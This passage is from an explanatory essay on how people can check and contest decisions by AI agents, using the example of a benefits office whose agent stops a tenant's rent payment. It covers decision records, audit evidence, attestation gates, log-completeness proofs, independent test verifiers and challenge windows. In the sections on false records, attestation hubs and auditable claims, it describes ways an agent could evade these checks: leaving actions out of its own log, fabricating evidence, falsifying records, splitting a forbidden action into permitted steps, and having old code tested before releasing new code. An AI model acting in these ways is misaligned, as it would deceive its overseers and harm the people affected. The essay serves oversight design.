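| Question | The office's entry |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | The office's AI agent: the tenant has undeclared income, so her housing payment should stop |
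| Why was the matter unsettled? | Bank data show who sent a deposit but not what it was for |
| On what material did the office decide? | Six months of transactions from one account, and her declarations. Nobody contacted her or the sender |
| Who or what decided? | A named caseworker, who adopted the agent's proposal |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Claimants with undeclared income lose the payment. The office counts regular deposits from a private person as income, and found three of €400 from one sender |
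| What is the result, and how long does it last? | The payment stops from the first of next month until she makes a new declaration |
| What does the decision not establish? | That she meant to deceive the office, or that she must repay earlier payments |
| What must stay true for the decision to hold? | The deposits are not loan repayments or transfers of her own money |
| Can someone re-derive it? | Yes, from the transactions and the rule, except for the caseworker's judgement that the deposits were regular |
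| On what grounds can she challenge it, and where? | By showing the review officer, before the first of next month, that the deposits were not income. The payment continues during the review |

The tenant can find the error in the entry on what must stay true, because she knows that the deposits are loan repayments. The entry on material shows that the office missed this because it looked at six months and asked nobody. She also learns where to send last year's statement and by when. But whether the payment actually continues during the review depends on the office's own procedure.

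An office that thought of loan repayments while filling in the form might have asked her about them. Prompting such questions could be the form's main benefit, but Brandes hasn't tried his format on real decisions, so he has no evidence either way. If the office hadn't thought of loans, she or an auditor could still have found the six-month limit.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) explains why the loan should settle the matter. The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that oblige decision-makers to reverse a decision by their own standards. The evidence can show that they had wrong information about the person, neglected information that would overrule the decision, or relied on one model when equally well-supported models disagree. The tenant's loan is neglected information. Every fact in the office's record is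 correct, but the office wants to stop payments only to people with undeclared income, so by its own principle it should keep paying her.

Freiesleben and colleagues also find that common explanation techniques are a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. Suppose one such technique shows that larger deposits would have lowered the tenant's risk score. That looks like a mistake in the model, but it may affect only accounts somewhat like hers, and the model could still be right about her.

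### What a computer can check in the record

Brandes distinguishes four easily confused properties of a record. Conformance means that the record has the right form, which a computer can check. Adequacy means that its entries are specific enough to use, which only a reader can judge. Fidelity means that the record accurately describes how the decision was made, including when the record was written, and nobody can establish this from the record alone. The merits are whether the decision was right. He calls a record sufficient if it is adequate and faithful, so a sufficient record can document a bad decision.

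He wrote three fictional records to show how little a check of form catches. They concerned a dataset label, the release of an image for an advertising campaign, and a change in a clinical trial register. He then made 164 copies, each with one defect. Schema validation, the standard automatic test that a document has the required sections, rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, which had defects such as a blank answer or a rule that cited evidence missing from the record. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields for answering the ten questions were empty.

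With three further checks, the computer rejected every defective copy. He points out that this proves little, because he invented both the defects and the checks. The example records he had earlier published with his format were more informative. They passed all four checks, although their entries on how to challenge the decision were identical for subjects as different as a disputed label and a piece of software. An office could give the tenant a similarly generic entry by writing "the information is correct" in the field for what must stay true. A computer check would confirm that the field was filled in, but she would learn nothing from it.

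### The reasons that platforms give

Online platforms in the EU already have to produce records of this kind. When a platform restricts a user's post or account, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction, including its territory and duration where relevant, and give the facts behind it. It must also disclose any use of automated means, name the law or contract term that the content broke, explain why the content falls under it, and tell the user how to seek redress. Platforms also submit a version without personal data to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion statements when Brandes checked it.

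Brandes compared the database's 35-field format with his ten questions. The format fully covers four of them: who decided, on what material, under which rule and with what result. It partly covers two more, what someone asserted and what the decision doesn't establish. It has no field for the other four: why the matter was unsettled, what the decision depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it, and how to challenge it. The last gap is less serious than it sounds, because the law requires the platform to tell users directly how to challenge a decision. He didn't look at the notices that users receive.

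He then examined 25 real statements from the database, one each from 25 platforms that he picked in a random order. A language model graded them against the ten questions, and he checked its grades. In 18 of them, the platform wrote nothing to explain why the item broke the rule, even though the format has a field for that. Most of these 18 repeated the rule or its category, or described the platform's process. If only a statement of fact about the particular item counts as an explanation, the number without one rises to 24. The one exception concerned a browser extension that the platform removed for requesting two named permissions the extension didn't use. Only two of the 25 statements touched on any of the four questions that the format leaves out.

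One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another admitted that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of its decision instead so that it could upload the statement.

The sample is tiny, 23 of the statements come from a single day, and no independent person repeated the grading. But Brandes had predicted in writing that most platforms would explain how their rule applied, and he was wrong. The benefits office's form could easily fail in the same way if nobody reads what the caseworkers enter.

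### When the record is false

Someone can also fill in every field with specific, readable lies. Brandes tried this with his record about the dataset label. In the true version, the human annotators split two to one, and a model's suggested label matched the minority's. He rewrote the record to show full agreement. The false version passed all four checks, and a reader would have found it adequate.

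He contrasts this with a truthful record of a bad decision. His rule for clinical trials flags changes that researchers make after they start enrolling patients, but in this record the system flagged a change made before the study started. The record also passed all four checks, but a reader who compared the two dates and applied the rule would notice the mistake and know where to report it. So a structured record helps outsiders catch an honest office's mistakes, but gives them little protection from an office or agent that lies about what it did.

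People do falsify such records. Brandes cites Chappidi and colleagues' survey of 100 practitioners on record-keeping for AI accountability. Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

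A record can mislead even when every item in it is genuine. In *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens when someone edits a claim after its approval, because the evidence and the approval belong to the earlier version. In the benefits office, a caseworker might approve a letter about three deposits, and the agent might then add a fourth before sending it. Tiltack and colleagues would tie each approval to one exact version and block publication if any check fails or can't reach a result.

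None of these authors claims to have solved the problem of false records. Chang and Chang concede that their checks "verify field consistency, not field truth". They would have the record show where each entry came from, and would test the system that writes the records by removing a decisive piece of evidence to see whether the verdict changes. That test could reveal a system that reaches its verdicts regardless of the evidence, but not that somebody had invented the evidence. Kadaboina would store a digital fingerprint of each source, so that an auditor could tell if anyone altered it later. An auditor couldn't use the fingerprint to detect that an agent in control of the source had fabricated it before the fingerprint was taken. Brandes says that people must compare the record with something that the decision-maker didn't write.

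The objection is mostly right, but a structured record makes a lie easier to expose than a bare "the system flagged it." Suppose the agent had falsely written that it searched two years of transactions and found no payment to the sender. An auditor could check this claim against the bank's log of the data it gave the agent, which would show only six months of transactions.

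## Evidence from other parties in place of the system's reasons: the audit view

The bank's log could expose that lie because the agent didn't write the log and couldn't change it. Auditors would base the whole procedure on records like this. In their view, nobody needs to judge the agent's reasoning if other parties confirm the facts that permit the action. The office would have to show, from records the agent didn't write, that the deposits arrived, that the tenant hadn't declared them, and that someone with authority approved the stop. It wouldn't matter how the agent picked her account.

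The audit view is attractive because reviewers don't have to understand a language model, trust it, or assume that it lies. Auditors seek outside evidence even when a company is honest, so reviewers can do the same regardless of what experiments show about how accurately models describe their own work.

### How auditors rank evidence

Company managers know more about their accounts than any outsider, and they usually want the accounts to look good. Auditors therefore rank evidence partly by its source. Under *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the American audit regulator (the PCAOB), evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence obtained indirectly, and an original document is better than a copy. Auditors may question the company's staff, but the answers alone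 can't support a conclusion that a safeguard works. Auditors also can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind, so forty pages of an AI agent's reasoning wouldn't be much stronger evidence than one page.

The FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), the British version of the international standard, adds that questioning people may produce evidence of a misstatement but ordinarily can't show that there isn't one. By the same logic, an agent's account can count against the agent. If the agent says it searched only six months of data, the office has good reason to look further.

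Outside evidence loses some of its value if it passes through the company first. Under a recent addition to AS 1105, auditors who get a third party's electronic data from the company must find out how the company received and handled it. They must also test whether the company changed it, or test the controls on that handling. The PCAOB (2025) applies this to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The same problem arises when a benefits office's agent downloads the bank data and passes on a copy. In August the IAASB (2026), which writes the international standard, proposed stronger requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. It is taking comments until 15 December.

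Auditors also distinguish occurrence, meaning that the recorded transactions happened, from completeness, meaning that the records include every transaction they should. To test occurrence, an auditor can pick an entry in the books and look for outside proof of it. To test completeness, the auditor has to start with outside evidence, such as a supplier's confirmation, and look for the matching entry, because an omitted transaction has no entry in the books to check.

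Companies also divide work so that one person can't commit a fraud alone. The employee who approves a payment is often not the one who makes it. An AI agent that selects the tenant, checks her data, approves the stop and carries it out removes this protection, even if it does each job well.

### Permission that depends on signed facts

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, applies the separation of duties to AI agents. His example is a doctor, whose deliberations nobody monitors, but who can prescribe a controlled drug only with a verified patient record, a check for interactions with other medicines, and a valid licence, each confirmed by a different institution. He would likewise let an agent plan however it wants, but withhold the credentials it needs to carry out designated high-risk actions. The agent would have to collect evidence and take it to a gatekeeper, which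 he calls a hub.

His main example is an agent that has written a new software feature and wants to release it to users:

1. The agent declares what it intends to do. The hub replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the attestations it requires. An attestation is a signed statement by a party other than the acting system that a particular fact holds.
2. The agent contacts a testing service, a code-review service and a security scanner. Each checks its own condition and signs the result together with the identifier and an expiry time. The agent can't forge these statements because it doesn't have the signing keys.
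3. The hub verifies the signatures and checks that every attestation carries the right identifier, that none has expired and that none is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule. The tests must have passed and covered at least 80 per cent of the code, two reviewers must have approved it with no comments left open, and the scanner must have found no critical or high-severity weaknesses. The hub refuses anything that the rule doesn't permit.
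5. If the rule permits the release, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a token for that action only. It adds the decision and the evidence to a log in which each entry depends on the earlier ones, so that anyone who alters an old entry invalidates those after it.

An outsider with the log can verify the signatures, apply the rule again and get the same answer. Landau and colleagues wanted agencies to be able to reproduce a decision, which an office can't guarantee with a commercial chatbot. The hub can reproduce its decisions because the final step doesn't use a language model.

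The arrangement also catches errors that a monitor that checks only the agent's commands would miss. For example, the command to release software looks the same whether or not the tests passed.

In the sample attestation, the testing service signs a statement that the tests passed with 94.2 per cent coverage, but the statement doesn't identify the code tested. Unless the hub ties each request to one version of the code, an agent could have an old version tested and then release a new one. Tiltack and colleagues' rule that an approval covers only one exact version would prevent this.

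Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub confirms only that a service signed a statement, not that the statement is true, so a dishonest service or someone with a stolen key can get a false statement past the check. A fact can also change between the check and the action, for example if a regulator revokes a licence. The expiry time limits this risk, and for facts that can change suddenly he suggests a very short expiry or another check just before the action.

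An agent can also pursue a harmful goal through a series of permitted steps. Suppose the benefits office requires attestations to stop a payment but not to reduce it by a fifth of its original amount. An agent could then cut a tenant's payment to nothing with five such reductions. Salfeld-Nebgen would add human review for unusual patterns, and he points out that doctors can abuse the rules in the same way. The audit view is weakest here because it does not examine the agent's reasoning, and each reduction looks harmless unless someone asks what it is for.

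He leaves the organisation to decide which actions need attestations and whether the rule is right. He has built a working demonstration but reports no test of whether it prevents mistakes.

### What an auditor can conclude from the logs

Operators also make claims about everything that an agent has done, such as "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works out what evidence would settle such a claim. The operator and the auditor must first specify four elements: the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records. An auditor cannot test the claim "our agent is safe", because it specifies none of the four elements.

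The auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish at least one violation. It is supported if the records can be shown to include every action and every action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

Zhao illustrates this with a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The records are constructed for teaching, and no agent was involved. The firm's claim about external emails becomes a narrower one, that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 followed version 3 of a policy. Under this policy, a signed-in person must approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sends the email. A permission server, separate from the agent, records these approvals, and a mail gateway records every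 delivery. The case passes through five states of evidence:

| What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which let it email any address and include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because settings don't record what the agent sent |
| For one email, the agent's log, the permission server and the gateway agree on the recipient and attachment. The server recorded a person's approval three seconds before the agent sent it | This email followed the policy, but the auditor must still match all the others |
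| For an email to a press address, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed it in the chat window. The server's complete log contains no permission for it | This email broke the policy, which contradicts the March claim |
| For another email, the agent's log mentions no permission, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email. The permission is missing from the surviving records but may have existed |
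| The agent's signed log passes its checks and lists three emails. The gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account |

The confirmation in the chat window shows how an operator could sincerely believe a false claim. A user may well have clicked to confirm the email to the press address, but the agent's own interface recorded that click, and the policy requires a permission from the server. Even a valid permission wouldn't show that the person understood what they were approving.

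Zhao then proves that an auditor can't support this kind of claim without certain kinds of evidence. The proofs assume that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their own log but don't invent any, and that independent writers accurately record whatever reaches them. For example, there could be two versions of March. In the first, every email had permission. In the second, the agent also sent an email without permission and left it out of its log. An auditor who reads only that log sees the same entries in both versions. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

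From this argument, Zhao derives three conditions for supporting a claim:

- **Coverage.** The auditor needs evidence that would reveal an action missing from the agent's log. An independent record, which neither the agent nor its operating team controls, can supply this if every relevant action has to reach it.
- **Authorisation.** An independent record must show that a person approved the particular recipient and attachment. If only the agent recorded the approval, the records would look the same in a version of March where nobody gave it.
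- **Completeness as well as integrity.** Signatures can show that nobody altered the entries in a log. They can't reveal an email that never had an entry, so the log would pass its checks in both versions of March.

A recent experiment by Dai and colleagues, which Zhao cites, illustrates the last condition. A log kept outside the agent's own software revealed all 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while the log that the software kept about itself revealed none, even though that log was protected against later changes.

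These results show that the claim is easier for outsiders to contradict than for the firm to support. Outsiders need only one genuine email and a complete list of permissions, while the firm has to account for every email in the month.

Meeting the conditions doesn't by itself prove a claim, since the agent might have a way around the gateway. The proofs also assume that the independent writers are accurate, and in Zhao's example these writers are other teams in the same firm. This arrangement protects against a faulty agent and a careless team, but much less against a firm that wants to hide something. The 27 documents in the humanities grants case show how much a whole organisation can leave out. Zhao also sets aside the auditor's independence, including who appoints and pays auditors, and hasn't yet tested the method.

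### When the builder writes its own tests

A genuine signature can still prove very little. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the testing service signs that the software passed its tests, but he doesn't say who wrote the tests. A coding agent often writes both the program and its tests. If it misunderstood the task, both can contain the same mistake, and the tests will pass.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes never accepting the builder's own tests as sufficient evidence. A separate verifier would write its first tests from the specification before seeing the program. It would show the builder examples of failures but keep the tests secret, so that the builder couldn't write code just to pass them. The verifier wouldn't repair anything, because that would make it a second builder. It would report what it couldn't check, and a person would decide whether to release the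 software. The builder couldn't choose or shut down its verifier, and the verifier would gain nothing from the builder's success.

They tested part of this arrangement on three small web services. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. All 15 programs were correct, so the experiment measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected. The builder's tests caught 85 per cent on average. Tests written by a second copy of the model, which had not seen the builder's conversation or tests, caught 95 per cent. Some of the difference came from behaviour that the builder had programmed correctly but not tested, such as recognising a repeated payment request after the user had logged in again.

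When GPT-5.5, from another company, served as the verifier, it caught no more faults than the builder's own tests did. The result comes from only one pair of models, so it may reflect GPT-5.5's ability at this task rather than the value of using a different company's model. Still, it suggests that an office shouldn't count a checker as independent just because it comes from another vendor, or dismiss one just because it runs on the same model as the builder.

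Used as an automatic gate, the independent tests would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs, with both rounds of checking by the second copy. Some of these errors came from the researchers' software, which ran many of the tests incorrectly. After the researchers fixed it, the tests would still have blocked eight. The builder had noticed the problem during the study and explained that the tests were failing because they were being run without the information they needed. This explanation wasn't proof, but it helped the researchers know where to look, and a procedure that excluded the builder's explanations would have lost it.

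*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for inspecting an agent's results instead of its record of them. The paper's checker works out what a task requires without seeing the agent's account, so the agent can't redefine the task as something easier. It then examines the files and programs the agent left behind. If only the agent's record supports the outcome, the checker leaves it unverified. The checker ranked a successful attempt first or joint first on 30 of 36 command-line tasks, each of which an agent had tried five times with mixed success. The same underlying model did so on 24 when it scored the written records of the attempts. The two methods differ in other ways, so the inspection may not explain the whole improvement. The checker can also misread the task and approve the wrong result.

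Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, extends the ban on self-certification to security decisions in general. Dykstra accepts that nobody will fully understand the AI systems that write code or change firewalls, but argues that an organisation can still be accountable for its partial understanding if it meets six conditions. It must state the limits and assumptions of its claims, keep evidence that others can inspect, make someone responsible, and record what remains unknown. It must also give the people concerned enough information to act, and keep all this up to date as the system changes.

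Dykstra calls evidence "decoupled" when it is outside the control of the agent whose action it supports. An organisation might test an agent's code with older tests that the agent can't edit, keep the approval rules and logs out of the agent's reach, or ask an independent reviewer to try to disprove its claims. The separation should be stronger when more is at stake. A second opinion from a model with the same instructions, tools, data and incentives is not very independent.

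An auditor could measure how long an organisation takes to notice that its evidence is out of date, which Dykstra calls invalidation latency. In the benefits office, an auditor could add a loan document to a test case and time how long the office takes to withdraw the proposal to stop the payment.

### True facts and a wrong rule

Suppose the benefits office adopts Salfeld-Nebgen's system. Its agent declares that it intends to stop the tenant's payment from the first of next month. The bank signs a statement that three deposits of €400 arrived from one sender. The office's claims database, which the agent can't edit, shows that she declared none of them, and the tenancy register shows that her address and rent are correct. A caseworker approves the stop on a separate server. Under the hub's rule, the office may stop a payment if a claimant has received three undeclared deposits from one private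 sender within six months.

Every signature is valid and every statement is true, so the hub stops the payment. If the office has complete independent records, an auditor could even support the claim that every stop that month followed its policy. As with Kadaboina's checks, the tenant would still lose her rent money over a repaid loan.

The office's rule treated the deposits as income, but the bank never attested that they were. Sion and April describe the same problem in software as a gap between what people need and what the specification says. They accept that checking a program against its specification can't close this gap. Their verifiers often noticed that a specification was ambiguous, but none asked whether an administrator should be able to read every user's documents, even though the researchers had used this question to illustrate an ambiguity.

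Auditing standards address this too by requiring evidence to be relevant as well as reliable. The bank's statement is excellent evidence that the deposits arrived but weak evidence that they were income. An auditor can see the difference only if the office has written down what it is trying to prove and the warrant connecting the deposits to income. So the audit view is right that the tenant doesn't need the agent's private reasoning, but she does need the office's reasons for its rule.

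The claimant also depends on whoever writes the rule to anticipate its exceptions. An office that thought of loan repayments could forbid the hub to stop a payment if the claimant had earlier sent the same person a similar amount. If the bank then signed a record of her transfers that went back far enough to include the loan, the hub would not stop the payment, and nobody would have to judge the agent's reasoning. This would not work if she had lent the money in cash, because the bank would have no record of the loan to sign.

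Refusing an action whenever evidence is missing can also work against her. The rule protects her if the action that needs permission is stopping the payment. But if the office treats each monthly payment as the action, it could require a new attestation of her eligibility every time, and a fault at the bank would then leave her without money for rent. Before anyone collects a signature, the office has to decide who should bear the loss when evidence is missing, and it should have to defend that choice.

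In the humanities grants case, attestations could have helped get the facts right. A hub that required a signature from NEH staff might have blocked the termination of grants that the staff had marked as not applicable. But accurate labels wouldn't have cured the viewpoint discrimination that McMahon found, and the hub would still have enforced the unlawful criterion.

The tenant is most likely to know what the deposits were for, although she has an interest in the answer. An auditor wouldn't accept her word alone, or the agent's, but she could tell the office which old bank statement to request. The office could therefore make the hub wait for a review officer's signed confirmation that she received the proposal and was given time to answer it.

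## Publishing a decision and letting it stand unless someone objects in time

A hub that waits for a review officer's signature needs one for every claimant, including those who know they had undeclared income. Some designers argue that nobody has to approve a decision in advance if the office announces it, leaves it open to challenge for a fixed period, and reverses it when anyone shows that it is wrong. If nobody contests the decision before this challenge window closes, it stands.

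Letting decisions stand unless someone objects is attractive mainly because it saves time. An approver has to review every decision, whereas a forum that hears objections reviews only those that somebody thinks are wrong. The saving grows when an AI agent can go through ten thousand accounts overnight. Like public comment, the arrangement also draws on knowledge that only the people affected have. But it treats silence as agreement, although people stay silent for many other reasons.

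### Ten days between the award and the contract

Public procurement has used a challenge window for years. When a public authority buys a bridge or a computer system, it compares bids, chooses a winner and then signs a contract. A losing bidder who suspects the authority broke the rules needs to challenge the choice before the contract is signed, because it is hard to undo afterwards. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Directive 2007/66/EC* (2007), some authorities signed very quickly to make a disputed choice irreversible.

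The new directive therefore added a standstill to the European Union's *Council Directive 89/665/EEC* (1989), which governs challenges to public contracts. An authority that sends its decision electronically must wait at least 10 calendar days before it signs the contract, counted from the day after sending. If it uses the post, it must wait at least 15 days from the day after sending or 10 from the day after receipt. Member states can set longer periods.

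The authority has to send each losing bidder a summary of the reasons for its choice and a statement of exactly how long the standstill lasts. Bidders need both pieces of information to decide whether a challenge is worth bringing. The smoked-fish processors in *Nova Scotia* also had a period in which to object, but they couldn't use it properly because the agency had not disclosed its data.

If a bidder applies to an independent review body in time, the authority can't sign the contract until that body has decided either the case or whether to keep the contract on hold. This suspension, called a stay, is automatic, so the bidder doesn't have to persuade a judge that the delay is justified. It also protects a bidder who files on the last afternoon of the standstill, when the review body would otherwise have no time to act. Some countries make bidders complain to the authority first. That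 complaint also blocks signing until at least 10 days after the authority replies, so that the bidder can still go to the review body.

Bidders seem to care about being able to stop a contract before it is signed. The 2007 directive abolished a conciliation procedure for contracts with utilities such as water and energy companies because firms had shown no real interest in it. According to the preamble, one reason for this was that conciliation couldn't produce a binding order in time to prevent an unlawful contract.

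A review body must treat a contract as ineffective if the authority signed it so early that a bidder lost the chance to challenge the award first, and if the authority also broke the procurement rules in a way that hurt that bidder's chances of winning. For lesser breaches, a country can choose to fine the authority or shorten the contract. A review body may let an unlawful contract stand for overriding reasons of general interest, but the cost of delay or of a new tender doesn't count as such a reason.

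A dispute from Portugal has raised the question of when a court may lift the automatic stay. In an opinion summarised in Mondaq's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, argued that national law can't force a court to lift the stay merely because EU funds help pay for the contract. A court may, however, weigh the harm from keeping the stay, including the possible loss of EU money, against the harm from lifting it. A similar rule could apply to a benefits office. The office couldn't end a stay just by showing that waiting costs money, but it could ask the forum to weigh that cost against the harm to the tenant from lifting the stay.

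Countries may waive the standstill when only one bidder remains, because nobody is left who would want to challenge the award. They may also waive it in cases of extreme urgency, though bidders can still seek review after the contract is signed.

The same law has an even purer example of letting a decision stand unless someone objects. An authority sometimes gives a contract directly to one company without inviting bids. The Court of Justice has called this the most serious breach of procurement law when the authority has no right to do it. An authority that believes it has the right can publish a notice that names the company and justifies the choice, then wait at least 10 days before signing. A review body then can't declare the contract ineffective on the ground that the authority never advertised it. A contract of doubtful legality therefore gains considerable protection if nobody objects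 during the wait, even if the companies that might have objected never saw the notice.

These rules may soon have to fit a different procurement law. National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act* reports that on 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the three directives on how authorities award contracts, and that negotiators aim to finish by the end of 2027. The standstill is in a separate directive.

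In the United States, by contrast, the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 usually lets a federal agency sign a contract and have work begin at once. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. If the GAO notifies the agency of the protest within 10 days of the award, or within 5 days of the date offered for a required debriefing, the agency must normally suspend the work until the protest is over. The GAO has 100 days to decide. A senior official can override the suspension by finding in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances, or the best interests of the United States, require the work to go on.

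The European rule briefly delays every contract it covers, even if nobody objects. The American rule lets uncontested work start immediately, but a contractor may already have hired people when a protest stops the job. For the tenant, the default matters more than either time limit. Her rent money would keep coming during the objection window under the European default, but under the American one the office would stop the payment and restart it only after she objected, so she could lose a month's rent if the letter reached her late.

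### Optimistic rollups

Engineers have built a version of this arrangement in which a computer can settle the challenge. It comes from blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain together so that no single party can rewrite them. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, points out that a finalised blockchain transaction has "no undo button", so somebody has to catch a mistake before that stage. Having every computer check every transaction would catch it, but is slow and expensive. A rollup moves most of the calculation off the main chain and records only the data and results there. In an optimistic rollup, the main chain provisionally accepts each result without checking it:

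1. An operator collects a batch of transactions and calculates everyone's new balance.
2. The operator publishes the transactions and posts a short digital fingerprint of the new balances to the main chain. It also puts up a bond, which is money it will lose if the result proves false.
3. A challenge period begins, often about a week long. Anyone can download the transactions, repeat the calculation and compare the results.
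4. Someone who gets a different result can put up a bond and challenge the operator. In a common design, the two sides repeatedly halve the disputed calculation until they disagree about a single step. Twenty rounds are enough to find one wrong step among a million. The main chain then runs only that step, which shows who was right. This is called a fraud proof, and the loser forfeits the bond.
5. If no challenge succeeds before the period ends, the result becomes final.

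People can keep trading inside the rollup during the challenge period. They only have to wait when they withdraw money to the main chain, because the rollup couldn't get it back afterwards. A benefits office could similarly let its agent classify accounts and draft letters without waiting, but delay any step that would leave a tenant unable to pay rent.

In principle, one honest checker is enough to protect everyone who uses the rollup, because anybody can see the transactions and everybody who repeats the calculation correctly gets the same answer. The benefits office can't meet either condition, since it can't publish the tenant's bank account and no calculation can establish that three deposits were income.

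Blockchain programs face the second problem whenever they depend on events in the outside world, such as whether it rained in New York. They get such facts from a service called an oracle. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that an oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is correct. An optimistic oracle deals with this by inviting objections. Someone makes a claim and puts up a bond, and the program accepts the claim if nobody disputes it within the window. Anyone who disputes it must also put up a bond, and arbitrators or voters then decide who is right. No computer can settle the dispute by repeating a calculation, so the result depends on their judgement.

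### When a challenge is worth making

Both arrangements rely on people who check claims for money, so whether anyone checks depends on the size of the bonds. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) works out when a challenge is profitable. Its protocol, Recourse, compensates people for damage that an AI agent causes through an action it had permission to take, such as deleting too many rows of a database. The claimant states the remaining loss and puts up a bond, and others can dispute the amount within a set period. The agent has already acted by then, so this period doesn't delay it.

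The same calculation applies to any claim with a bond behind it, including one by a benefits office that a tenant had undeclared income. Let b be the claimant's bond, g the challenger's bond as a share of b, c the cost of checking the claim, and p the probability that the challenge succeeds. A challenger who wins receives b. A challenger who loses forfeits g × b. Both have spent c. The expected gain is therefore:

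p × b − (1 − p) × g × b − c

The challenger breaks even when this equals zero. Dividing by b and collecting the terms that contain p gives p × (1 + g) = g + c/b, so the threshold is:

p* = (g + c/b) / (1 + g)

Someone who cares only about the money should challenge if p is above p*. Three examples show how much the bonds matter:

| Claimant's bond (b) | Challenger's bond | Cost of checking (c) | Threshold (p*) |
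|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 (g = 1) | 50 | 0.525 |
| 1,000 | 200 (g = 0.2) | 50 | about 0.21 |
| 100 | 100 (g = 1) | 50 | 0.75 |

With equal bonds of 1,000, a dispute is worthwhile only if the challenger is slightly more than 50% sure of winning. Cutting the challenger's bond to 200 makes it worthwhile to dispute claims that are probably true, because one win pays for several losses. Challengers who are only just confident enough to dispute would lose almost four in five challenges, and each failed challenge would delay a valid claim. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that low bonds encourage people to obstruct valid claims deliberately. To guard against this, they rely partly on an arbitration service whose rules make the losing side pay the fees, but they haven't verified that protection themselves.

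The last row shows why small claims get the least protection. Checking costs as much as before, but here the cost equals half of the possible winnings, so a challenger needs to be 75 per cent sure of winning. A false claim with a 60 per cent chance of being exposed would go unchallenged.

Accurate systems also discourage people from checking them. Suppose that a check always reveals whether a claim is false, and that a watcher disputes only the false ones. She never loses her own bond, but each check costs her 50. If she wins the operator's bond of 1,000 for each false claim, watching is profitable only if more than one claim in twenty is false. If an AI system makes one false claim in fifty, she would spend 2,500 on checks for every 1,000 she won, and would do better to stop. The system could then get worse without anyone noticing. To keep her watching, the operator would have to put up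 a bond of more than 2,500 per claim or pay her directly.

In a simulation by Bindschaedler and colleagues, losses were 3,782 units when claims were honest and 18,853, about five times as much, when claimants inflated their losses and no challenger appeared. With a challenger present, the protocol caught the inflated claims. In another run, a group of colluding watchers produced a false-rejection rate of 58 per cent. The failures were artificial and the simulation assumed the worst case, so these numbers don't predict what would happen in practice. The protocol doesn't pay anyone to watch, and its designers accept that small or obscure claims will remain exposed until somebody does.

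### Telling people where to object

People can't use a challenge window if they don't know it exists. *Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions* (Pinto, 2026) proposes a technical format in which an agent's permission to act would include details of how to object. Pinto submitted the draft as an individual in August to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is a work in progress that the IETF hasn't endorsed, and it expires on 2 March 2027.

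In Pinto's running example, a platform authorises an agent to suspend Alice's account. The permission is valid and signed, the software that carries out the suspension checks it, and a receipt records what happened. This could satisfy an auditor, but Alice took no part in the authorisation and may not learn from these documents where to object, by when, or whether an objection would affect the suspension. She also can't tell whether the platform named a different forum after she complained.

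Under the draft, the platform would have to settle these points in a signed document and tie it to the permission for this particular suspension. The document names the forum and the address for submissions, and fixes the procedure, the time limit, the effect of an objection, and the policy on standing (who may bring a challenge). It identifies each policy by a digital fingerprint, so the platform can't quietly change the rules posted at the same web address. To prove that it did all this before the suspension, the platform needs a record signed by the executing software that includes the document's fingerprint, or equally strong evidence of the order of events; a date typed in by the platform isn't enough.

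The draft also distinguishes naming a forum from showing that the forum has agreed to hear objections. A platform could name an ombudsman who has never heard of it. To claim agreement, the platform needs the forum's signature, either for Alice's case or for a precisely defined class of cases that includes hers. Even a genuine signature doesn't show that the forum still answers messages.

The time limit must run from a verifiable event, such as the delivery of the notice, its entry in a public log, or the suspension itself. The draft's sample document allows 30 days from delivery. A signed notice proves that the platform issued it, but not that it arrived or that Alice read it. If evidence of delivery is missing, the verification software must report the window as "indeterminate" instead of choosing another starting date. Alice must also be able to reach the information in at least one way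 that doesn't depend solely on her suspended account, since the suspension would otherwise take away her means of contesting it.

An objection can have one of three effects:

- **None.** Alice can argue her case, but the suspension goes ahead or stays in force.
- **A hold before execution.** If the forum accepts her objection in time, the executing software doesn't carry out the suspension. The window can't start at the moment of suspension in this case, because she has to be able to object beforehand.
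- **A fence after execution.** The suspension has already happened, but an objection prevents it from becoming final. The platform might, for example, be unable to delete the account. A fence doesn't give Alice her account back.

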